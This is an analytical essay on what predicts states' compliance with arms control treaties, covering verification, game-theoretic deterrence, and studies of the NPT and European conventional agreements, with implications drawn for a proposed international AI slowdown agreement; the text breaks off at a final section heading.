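# What Predicts Compliance with Arms Control Agreements, and What This Implies for an AI Slowdown

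## What counts as compliance, cheating and withdrawal?

Arms control is military cooperation between states that might one day fight each other. It aims to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it comes, or to lower the cost of preparing for it. This is roughly how the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it in 1961, and their definition is still the most widely accepted. Arms control includes caps on numbers of weapons, bans on whole types, limits on where troops may be stationed, and measures against accidental war. Such agreements are uncommon. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's book on how adversaries negotiate limits, counts about 225 since 1713, so they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

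The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes one camp that thinks arms control agreements do little to restrain America's adversaries and restrain American forces too much, and another that values them for limiting forces and guarding against surprise. That old dispute now bears on a proposed AI slowdown agreement, in which states, chiefly the United States and China, would limit the pace or level of frontier AI development, up to a full pause. No such agreement exists, so any guess about whether states would keep one has to start from the weapons agreements they have already kept, broken or left.

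### The agreements that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of treaties. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) restricted Germany's armed forces after the First World War, and the Allies supervised the limits on German soil until they ended their supervision during the 1920s. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the large warships of the leading naval powers. Britain and the United States held Japan to a ratio of six to their ten. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the naval treaties with suppressing naval competition until the mid-1930s. But Germany and Japan both cheated on their interwar commitments, as Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

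The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers. All its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept "safeguards", meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for their nuclear material. The treaty is still in force, but *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the members' 2026 review conference failed.

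Several other treaties bound Washington and Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles; the United States withdrew in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspections. The United States left in 2019, after accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden missile. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026. That month a senior US arms control official knew of no informal deal to keep observing its limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990, which had more parties, capped tanks, artillery and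 other heavy weapons across the continent. Russia withdrew in November 2023.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapon for every member. Of the two, only the CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, distinguishes agreements between rivals from universal agreements, and the distinction affects what "leaving" means. An agreement between rivals works like a contract, so one side can reasonably quit when the other substantially violates it. A universal agreement sets a norm for everyone, so if one member of the CWC keeps nerve gas, another gains little by quitting in response.

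### Keeping, breaking, suspending, leaving

Compliance is behaviour that meets an agreement's obligations, whether or not the agreement caused it. For example, a country with no shipyards complies with a cap on battleships without trying. States mostly join agreements they already intended to keep. Because of this selection effect, a high compliance rate may reflect which states signed more than how the agreement changed their behaviour.

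Violations differ greatly in seriousness. A technical violation breaks the letter of an obligation through delay, error or a contested reading of the text, with no plan to gain a forbidden capability. By the end of 2024, for example, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia had not brought into force the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. Department of State's annual report to Congress, mentions the lapse, but none of the three is among the countries whose nuclear conduct it then examines. A deliberate violation is one that a government chooses, usually in secret and usually for advantage, but it can still be trivial. British officials in the 1930s accepted that spies would miss small excesses in warship tonnage and were not very concerned, because a large excess would be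 noticed. They worried about militarily significant violations, which are large enough to change the likely result of a war or crisis.

Someone also has to decide whether a violation has occurred. The US State Department uses the word "violation" only when it has determined that a state acted against a legally binding obligation. When the facts or the law are uncertain, it records a "compliance concern". For example, it did not find enough evidence to conclude that Burma violated the NPT in 2024, but remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness over past nuclear work. For political commitments without legal force, the department uses the term "adherence". These distinctions are careful, but the United States is judging its rivals in a document that also finds it in compliance with all its own obligations.

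Defection means ceasing to observe an agreed limit, either by cheating or by withdrawing. A state cheats if it violates the limit in secret while claiming to comply, and withdraws if it leaves the agreement openly, usually under a clause that requires notice. A state may do one after the other. The State Department found that North Korea was already violating the NPT's safeguards article and its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons when it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

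The New START dispute doesn't fit neatly under compliance, cheating or withdrawal, and a researcher who codes it as any one of them will lose information. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and refused inspections and data exchanges but, as Defence Blog reported in *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, claimed to abide by it in other respects. The United States called this a violation. It responded by withholding its own data, notifications and missile-test telemetry and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, but kept to the treaty's central limits. Both governments acted openly, and neither withdrew.

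### Watching, and having time to react

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. Monitoring is the gathering part. A state can monitor another unilaterally, by satellite or espionage, without the other state's help. Cooperative monitoring requires the monitored state's consent and includes inspections, declarations and sensors on its territory. The transparency-security tradeoff can make consent hard to get, because inspectors with enough access to confirm compliance may also learn things that weaken their host.

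*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, argues that monitoring need not be perfect to deter cheating, because a cheat can never be sure of going unnoticed, or for how long. Monitoring does have to detect violations early, because the other side has few good options once the forbidden weapon is ready. A breakout is a rapid move from observing a limit to holding the forbidden capability. The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the point at which a response comes too late. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so the window was long. Aircraft between the wars were harder to control because factories making commercial planes could soon switch to bombers. Aviation was dual-use, meaning it had both civilian and military uses, and the great powers never agreed to limit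 it.

### Why rivals cheat, and why they sometimes don't

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two states have agreed to a limit, and each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to it or arm in secret. The payoffs below are illustrative, with State A's first in each cell.

| | B keeps the limit | B arms in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
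| **A arms in secret** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by arming. A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by keeping the limit. This can happen even if neither is aggressive, as long as each chooses the option that gives it more.

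Cheating can become worth less than restraint when the choice is repeated. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, each values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's, and each will abandon the limit for good once it catches the other cheating. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30. A state that cheats and is caught within the year gets 5 that year and 1 every year after, which is worth 14 after discounting.

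That calculation assumes certain detection. If the other side catches a cheat with probability *d* each year, the cheat goes on collecting 5 until the year its luck runs out. Write *T* for the yearly payoff from undetected cheating and *w* for the weight on next year's payoff. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating when

*d* ≥ (*T* − 3)(1 − *w*) ÷ 2*w*

With *T* = 5 and *w* = 0.9, the threshold is about 11 percent a year, so even fairly poor monitoring can deter cheating. If the prize for cheating rises to 10, the threshold rises to 39 percent. At 20 it is 94 percent, and above 21 even certain detection is not enough. Impatience also raises the threshold. If a government gives next year only 60 percent of this year's weight, deterring it from cheating for the original prize of 5 takes a 67 percent chance of detection. When incentives change like this after a government signs an agreement,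 its promise to comply stops being credible, even if it was sincere when it signed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

The dilemma in the table assumes that the victim of cheating can always go back to arming and collect 1, but a successful breakout may take away even that payoff. Coe and Vaynman include this danger in a bargaining model in which a state pays a cost each period for some chance, λ, of obtaining a new weapon, while its rival detects a failed attempt with probability τ. The rival always notices a finished weapon, so it discovers cheating with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 10 percent and τ at 50 percent, that is 55 percent a period. But 10 of those 55 percentage points come from successful attempts, when the cheater already has the weapon and can demand better terms. The faster a state can arm, and the more the weapon would change a war, the better the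 monitoring has to be.

### Turning treaties into data

To study what predicts defection, researchers must turn this history into a table, and what they put in each row determines much of what they can learn.

One option is to treat each agreement as a single observation. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. The list includes proposals that were never adopted, so researchers can use it to study which proposals became treaties, but they need other evidence to study who complied. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, codes nearly 200 treaties by how they supply information about performance, and Lippert compares more than 30 European agreements over a century to see which succeeded. Data of this type can show whether agreements with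 inspections outlast those without. They are poor at showing which member cheats, because even the NPT, with its roughly 190 members, is a single row.

The other common choice is the country-year, with one row for each state in each year. Following 190 members for 50 years gives 9,500 rows, enough to test whether a new enemy or a lost ally tends to come before a weapons programme. That count somewhat overstates the evidence, because most of the information comes from the few states that tried to build weapons. Nearly all the rows record nothing happening, and Sweden's row for 1985 adds little to its row for 1984.

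Vaynman's Adversarial Agreements Dataset uses pairs of states as its unit of analysis and includes pairs that reached no agreement, so that Vaynman can test what affects the likelihood of an agreement and the amount of monitoring in it. The version in Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, also titled *Enemies in Agreement*, covers 1816 to 2007. The main outcomes are whether states signed an agreement and how it was designed. Whether they later complied is a separate question that is much harder to code.

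### The violations nobody recorded

Compliance is hard to measure because researchers can count only the cheating that somebody found. For example, two treaties might have the same number of members. Under the first, 10 members cheat and weak monitoring catches 30 percent of them, so researchers count 3 violations. Under the second, 5 members cheat and strict inspection catches 90 percent of them, so researchers count 4 or 5. The second treaty appears to have more violations, even though half as many members cheated.

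Inspection deters some cheats and exposes more of the rest, so it can either lower or raise the number of recorded violations. For example, if detection rose from 30 to 90 percent, the number of cheats would have to fall by more than two-thirds, from 10 to 3, before recorded violations fell. A regression of recorded violations on inspection could therefore make it look as if inspection causes cheating.

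The detection rate is almost never known, so it is hard to estimate how much cheating the recorded cases miss. If the rate were known to be 30 percent, 3 recorded cases would imply 10 real ones. Without that information, 3 recorded cases are equally consistent with 3 real cases and perfect detection or with 30 real cases and a detection rate of 10 percent. Chance also affects what is detected. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, and the concealment collapsed only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Without his defection, anyone coding Iraq's conduct in those years would have had less evidence of cheating.

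The record can also include false accusations. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false accusations, and Iraq provides examples of both. In 2002, US intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, largely because it presumed that a skilled concealer would leave no evidence, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Researchers may also miss sound findings, because the State Department puts some of them only in classified annexes. Open withdrawals are much easier to count, because the departing state normally announces them.

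## Do high compliance rates show that treaties restrain states?

Scholars often say that states keep most of the agreements they sign. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly every nation meets nearly all its obligations nearly all the time. Since the 1990s, political scientists and lawyers have disagreed about whether this means that an arms agreement has a good chance of holding even if negotiators do little to provide for punishing violators. The managerial school thinks that most governments mean to comply and that lapses call for clarification or help. Its critics think that governments comply because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them, and that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement.

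### The managerial view

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case for the managerial view in *On Compliance*. They don't claim to have measured compliance, and they doubt that anyone can. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against the two invasions. So they treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption. They think the opposite claim, that states break agreements whenever it suits them, is equally untestable.

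Chayes and Chayes base part of their case on how governments work. Constantly reconsidering every obligation would take a lot of effort, so ministries follow the existing rule unless something important has changed, and an official who wants to break it has to win over many colleagues. States also choose which treaties to join, and long negotiations let each government shape the terms and sometimes change its mind about what it wants. Officials also feel bound by law and resent it when others ignore it. Chayes and Chayes argue that a Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited American response if there had been no ABM Treaty, but that building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the board and endangered other cooperation for years.

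On this view, most lapses happen because the wording is vague, the state lacks money or administrative capacity, or large changes take time. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

Some arms control provisions are ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the country and face outward. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it is unclear whether that counts as the periphery. The United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters during modification work, although SALT I, the 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles, barred deliberate concealment. The Reagan administration later tested parts of a space-based missile defence under its own classified rules about what the ABM Treaty allowed. Chayes and Chayes doubt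 that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

Their examples of weak capacity include the successor states of the Soviet Union, many of which might have lacked the expertise or money to destroy the weapons covered by START, the 1991 treaty on strategic arms. Even the United States and West Germany, which had the will and the means to control nuclear exports, failed to stop suppliers on their territory from helping Iraq's weapons programme.

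One Soviet violation was harder to excuse than the others. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States accused the Soviet Union of numerous arms control violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes regard the radar as the only one that was not open to reasonable dispute. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Until then, the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence. Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to the treatment of speeding on highways, where drivers routinely exceed the limit by about ten miles an hour without the police or the public minding much.

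The comparison helps explain why treaties survive violations, but it is weaker evidence that governments meant to comply. A government that planned to cheat would also welcome vague wording. Some observers thought that the Soviet Union chose the sites of its earlier radars to test the American reaction, and that American silence encouraged it to build the next one further inland. Krasnoyarsk also counts against the view that enforcement is unimportant, because the United States imposed a penalty that the treaty did not provide for, by making progress on future agreements conditional on settling the matter.

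### The enforcement view

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what the managerial school infers from it. Governments choose their treaties, so a low rate of violations may only show that the treaties were easy to keep. Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

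A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A ban on a weapon that nobody plans to build has no depth, while a treaty that halves two growing arsenals is deep. An AI slowdown agreement would be deep if it stopped training runs that developers were about to start.

They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma about tariffs to show why depth matters. Without a treaty, each of two countries would charge a 100 percent tariff, and each values next period's payoff at 95 percent of this period's. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of suspending it for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't protect a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Governments that understood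 this would not sign anything deeper unless they had a stronger way to punish cheating, so the hardest agreements would never appear in the compliance statistics.

The Cold War record gives this argument some support, because each government could comply with SALT I and SALT II while doing roughly what it had already planned. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, but it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building and allowed both sides more submarine-launched missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985. Counting cruise missiles, the permitted total of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent.

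The interwar naval treaties required much more, and Downs and colleagues regard the Washington treaty as both the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. Vague wording cannot explain most of this, and neither can lack of capacity, since building an oversized ship takes more capacity than building a legal one. The battleship *Yamato*, which Downs and colleagues also cite, is a poor example. It was almost twice as heavy as Japan had announced, but Japan laid it down in 1937, after leaving the naval treaties.

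The agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, the CFE Treaty greatly reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. None had strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements can be deep, but question whether these three were as deep as they look. They argue that because the Soviet political system was collapsing, its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. Using that production as a baseline would be like measuring NATO's effect by comparing Germany during the Second World War with Germany afterwards.

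This is a fair point, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. A critic can therefore call almost any well-kept agreement shallow after the fact. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, as the baseline. START was deep by either measure. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Their evidence does show that we can learn little from good compliance with easy agreements about how states would treat a hard one.

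### Screening and constraining

Suppose 100 states join a treaty banning a weapon. Ninety-five never wanted it, and the other five build it anyway. The compliance rate is 95 percent, and the treaty has restrained nobody. Now suppose 100 states join a second treaty, and 50 of them want the weapon. Forty give it up because of the treaty, and ten cheat. Compliance is only 90 percent, but the treaty has kept 40 states from having the weapon.

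In the first case the treaty only screens, and the whole compliance rate is a selection effect. In the second it constrains, meaning that membership changes what states do. Comparing members with non-members does not separate the two, because

*observed gap = effect of the treaty on its members + gap that would have existed anyway*

If 95 percent of members and 70 percent of non-members go without a weapon, the gap is 25 percentage points. But if 90 percent of the members would have gone without it anyway, the treaty accounts for only 5 of those points.

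von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on a treaty with much better data than any arms agreement. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, members that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of country-years, and the others did so in 76 percent. Much of this difference came before the promise. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signature. The IMF encouraged this, since it generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

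Standard regressions can control for traits that researchers measure, such as economic growth, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a government's private commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign and the later behaviour jointly, and estimated how strongly their unexplained parts were correlated. The correlation was strong among signatories, meaning that the unmeasured traits that made countries sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. She concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain them.

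Beth Simmons, whose earlier study had estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points, disagreed. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. Ratification is burdensome, so mainly governments that intend to comply will ratify. Some of them later face unforeseen temptations to break the treaty, and they try harder to resist than a government that never promised, because they have staked their reputations on complying.

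They also found technical faults in von Stein's model, which put the comparable effect at 13 points. One of its variables predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes such estimates unreliable. When they removed just the correction for selection, the estimated effect rose by only about 4 points, so most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time. They then matched between 42 and 47 new signatories with very similar countries that had not signed, and estimated that signing made restrictions 24 percentage points less likely in the following year. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries.

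Simmons and Hopkins argue more convincingly that a treaty that screens states can also constrain them. The size of the effect is less certain, since reasonable modelling choices could halve it even with thousands of observations of behaviour that governments conduct fairly openly. The effect of arms control treaties is likely to be harder to estimate, because weapons programmes are rarer and secret.

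### How much did the Non-Proliferation Treaty do?

Researchers have run into the same problem with the NPT. Fuhrmann and Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) tabulated thirteen quantitative studies of whether NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Six found that they were, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviews that literature and what Fuhrmann and Lupu added to it.

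Their data are country-years from 1970 to 2000. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, as a stand-in for its prior willingness to join. They then paired members with non-members that were very similar on this estimate and other measured characteristics. For example, they might pair a member with an estimated 60 percent chance of ratifying and a non-member that had the same chance. If the two really were equally willing to give up nuclear weapons, a later difference in their behaviour would probably be due to the treaty.

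In a regression on the matched pairs, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for treaty members, a reduction of about 83 percent. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire the weapons.

These estimated effects are large, but their accuracy depends on how well the model accounts for what governments wanted. A leader who has privately ruled out the bomb is both more likely to sign the treaty and less likely to build one. If the model omits that private decision, its estimate of the treaty's effect will include the decision's effect too. Governments that want the bomb have strong reasons to hide it, so the information researchers most need is hard to get. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that an omitted factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their finding, but a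 smaller one could still mean that the true reduction is much less than 83 percent.

CSIS illustrates the difficulty with three hypothetical countries that join the same treaty. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and joined for the civilian technology and good standing. The second wanted them but gave in to pressure from allies and joined, after which inspections and the threat of sanctions kept it from going ahead. In the third, the leaders who joined were sincere, but their successors regretted joining. All three appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and all three governments would say they never wanted them. CSIS therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", an econometric term for a question that the available data cannot answer by any method of analysis.

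The small number of cases makes this worse. Historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and changing a few dates can change a study's result. Some non-members are also hard to match with any member. No NPT member closely resembles Israel, for example.

Even a perfect comparison of members with non-members would not show what would have happened without the treaty. To support the NPT, nuclear suppliers agreed not to export sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons. If this also made it harder for non-members to build a bomb, the comparison understates the treaty's effect. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. That difference does not prove that the treaty worked, because the forecast may have been wrong.

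The evidence that withstands these objections is mostly about how the treaty works. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that safeguards produced information about secret programmes that other states used when they imposed sanctions or threatened force. It notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left three years before its first test. The treaty therefore probably made bombs harder to build and programmes easier to stop, though this evidence doesn't show how many bombs it prevented. Fuhrmann and Lupu's results and this evidence together make it reasonable to think that the treaty restrained some members, though probably far fewer than complied.

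The case that treaties restrain states is most persuasive where leaders changed their minds, or lost power, after joining. The original signatories' aims cannot explain why their successors kept complying. Those successors could leave the treaty, but expelling the inspectors would alert the governments most likely to stop them.

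## Which agreements between rivals lasted?

Many members of the NPT probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so their restraint is weak evidence about treaties between states that are arming against each other. Lippert (2024) studied such treaties in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, comparing 22 legally binding agreements since 1919 that limited the conventional forces of rivals in Europe. He counts the United States as a European power because of its role in the continent's security, and includes the INF Treaty because it banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. By his scoring, 13 succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed.

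Lippert counts an agreement as successful if it lasts and its parties do not go to war over the matter it covered. He gives 0 to agreements that lasted less than ten years, 0.4 to those that lasted ten to twenty, and 0.6 to those that lasted more than twenty before suspensions or withdrawals undid them. He gives 1 to agreements that are still in effect, grew into a similar agreement, or became unnecessary because the rivalry ended. He treats these scores as guidelines and adjusts them to the context.

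This measures durability, which can differ from compliance. Germany complied with the Anglo-German Naval Treaty of 1935, partly because it could not yet build more ships than the treaty allowed, but the treaty scores 0 because war came within a few years. The 2008 peace plan for Georgia scores 1 because the fighting has not resumed, even though Russia violated several of the plan's terms.

### How the comparison works

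Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, a method Charles Ragin introduced in 1987 for finding combinations of circumstances that go with an outcome. It can work with as few as 12 or 15 cases, according to Mello's *Qualitative comparative analysis* (2023).

The researcher first chooses the circumstances, which the method calls conditions. Lippert chose four:

- Great-power rivalry, meaning that at least two of the parties were great powers and rivals.
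- National limits, meaning caps on weapons or troops across a whole country.
- Demilitarisation, meaning limits on forces in one particular area, such as an island or a border strip.
- Delegation, meaning that the parties handed the running of the agreement to an outside body, such as an international organisation.

Lippert then scores every case from 0 to 1 on each condition and on the outcome. Rivalry, national limits and demilitarisation are either present or absent. For delegation, Lippert adds up nine features of the outside body, such as independent staff and the power to inspect or enforce, and converts the total into a score. The INF Treaty gets 0 for delegation, although it allowed inspections, because the two governments ran it themselves.

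The scores go into a truth table with one row for each possible combination of the four conditions, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rows. Lippert's agreements fall into nine of these rows, leaving seven empty.

Each row then gets a consistency score, which measures how far its cases share an outcome, and a coverage score, which measures how much of that outcome the row accounts for across all the cases. By convention, a row needs a consistency of at least 0.75 to count towards a path to the outcome, and Mello suggests aiming for coverage of 0.6 or more.

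One row contains the agreements that put national limits on rival great powers without a demilitarised area or an outside body. A case's failure score is 1 minus its success score.

| Agreement | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaties (1930 and 1936) | 0 | 1 |
| Anglo-German Naval Treaty (1935) | 0 | 1 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.0 |

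The row's consistency with failure is 3.0 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which just meets the minimum. The INF Treaty therefore forms part of a path to failure, although its own score is closer to success. The failure scores of all 22 agreements total 6.8, so the row's coverage is 3.0 ÷ 6.8 = 0.44.

Finally, software compares the rows that pass and removes conditions that make no difference. For example, the ceasefire agreements for Cyprus, Northern Ireland and the Transdniestria region of Moldova all succeeded. Each had an outside body and a demilitarised area, and none had national limits or great-power rivalry. The Western European Union's arms controls of 1954 had the same features except the demilitarised area, and they also succeeded. The software therefore drops demilitarisation and reports a simpler path to success: an outside body, no national limits and no great-power rivalry.

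### Caps failed more often than demilitarised places

The tallies below count the full successes condition by condition. They use Lippert's scores and treat a delegation score below 0.5 as no delegation.

| Condition | Full successes where present | Full successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivalry | 8 of 15 | 5 of 7 |
| National limits | 3 of 9 | 10 of 13 |
| Demilitarised area | 11 of 16 | 2 of 6 |
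| Outside body | 8 of 10 | 5 of 12 |

Rivalry between great powers does not by itself predict whether an agreement will succeed. The fifteen agreements between rival great powers did slightly worse than the others, but three more successes among them would have closed the gap.

National limits have a much worse record. Eight agreements capped the forces of countries in a great-power rivalry, and only two fully succeeded. One was the group of settlements the Allies imposed on the Axis states after the Second World War, and the other was the 1990 settlement for Germany. Lippert argues that this is because a cap fixes the balance of forces at one point in time, while the actual balance keeps changing.

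Lippert concludes that national limits combined with great-power rivalry lead towards failure, but on his own scores that combination has a failure consistency of only 0.53. The consistency reaches 0.75 only when the agreement also has neither a demilitarised area nor an outside body.

Agreements to demilitarise territory did better, even where great powers were rivals and no outside body was in charge. The Spitsbergen Treaty of 1920, which covers a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, and the Åland convention of 1921, which covers Finnish islands in the Baltic, are both still in force. The belligerents remilitarised these islands during the Second World War, but Lippert points out that the treaties permitted this and that both places were demilitarised again afterwards. The Lausanne agreements of 1923 on the Turkish Straits lasted until 1936, when they were replaced by the Montreux Convention,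 which Turkey still enforces.

Demilitarising an area does not guarantee success, though. The study's other path to failure covers two agreements between Russia and Finland, the Tartu agreement of 1920 and the Moscow Treaty of 1940. Both demilitarised territory without involving an outside body, and both ended in war.

### The same conditions with different endings

The 1999 agreement on Kosovo, the 2008 plan for Georgia and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine are in the same row of the truth table. All three had a demilitarised area, an outside body and no national limits, and involved rivalry between Russia and the West. Kosovo and Georgia score 1, while Minsk scores 0.

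The Minsk agreements failed despite extensive monitoring. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had more than 1,000 staff in Ukraine, flew drones and spent over 70 million euros a year on its monitoring mission. Lippert reports at least 1.4 million violations between 2015 and 2019.

The delegation scores don't reflect a difference in enforcement. In Kosovo, the outside body was a NATO-led force authorized to use military force against violations. The monitors in Ukraine were unarmed, and local forces repeatedly kept them out of areas they had come to inspect. But enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the ceasefire in Georgia has held even though the European Union's monitors do not operate in the separatist regions.

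Lippert suggests that the stakes differed. NATO had decisively defeated Yugoslavia, so neither Yugoslavia nor Russia was likely to contest the Kosovo agreement. In Georgia, Russia already controlled the territory it wanted. In Ukraine, it may have regarded any loss of influence as too great a threat to accept. His four conditions do not measure how much a state wants to overturn an agreement, which may have mattered more in these cases than the agreements' terms.

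### How much depends on the scoring?

The path to failure through national limits rests on four cases and passes by the smallest possible margin, so changing one score can remove it. Lippert gives the CFE Treaty 0.4 because Russia suspended its participation in 2007, after about 15 years. But the other parties kept implementing the treaty until 2023, and Lippert's 2025 thesis describes it as having run for at least 30 years. His rule allows a score of 0.6 for an agreement that lasts more than 20 years and then breaks down. With that score for the CFE Treaty, the row's consistency falls to 0.70 and the path disappears.

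Other choices strengthen the finding. The thesis also includes a version of the analysis that covers 19 agreements, uses only yes-or-no scores, and counts both the INF and CFE treaties as failures. In that version, the row's consistency is 1, the highest possible value. The finding can therefore look certain or absent, depending on how one judges two treaties that worked for years and then collapsed.

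That version also has a different main result, that delegation is sufficient for success. The 2024 article adds three agreements, all successes, yet no longer reports delegation as sufficient by itself. This is mostly because two rows with an outside body have success consistencies of 0.71 and 0.70, just below the cut-off. If both had passed, every occupied row with an outside body would have led to success.

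Even so, we cannot tell from the record whether an outside body would have saved the INF Treaty, because none of the 22 agreements combined national limits on rival great powers with an outside body without also demilitarising an area. An AI slowdown agreement under an international inspectorate would probably have this same untested combination.

Some of the coding of demilitarisation is also doubtful. The article treats the Montreux Convention and the Georgia plan as demilitarising an area, but its appendix says that neither did. Montreux restricts the passage of warships through the Straits and puts no limits on fortifications ashore. The Georgia plan called for forces to return to their earlier positions but set no specific limits. Even if Georgia were recoded, Kosovo and Minsk would still have the same conditions and opposite outcomes.

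Scoring by duration favours recent agreements. In 1936, a researcher would have given the Tartu agreement a 1 because it was still in effect after 16 years, but it collapsed three years later. The Georgia plan was also 16 years old when Lippert published his article.

A more serious problem is that the study mixes mild agreements with demanding ones. Keeping soldiers off Spitsbergen demands much less of a government than giving up a class of missile. The demilitarisation agreements may have lasted because they required little, in which case Downs and colleagues' objection to easy treaties applies here too. Spitsbergen did have some military value, since German and Allied forces fought over it during the Second World War. But Åland and the INF Treaty differ both in design and in what the parties gave up, and 22 cases are too few to separate the effects of the two. Lippert himself doubts that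 demilitarising a small area would do much to reduce a rivalry between great powers, because they compete over so much territory.

### Could the pattern be chance?

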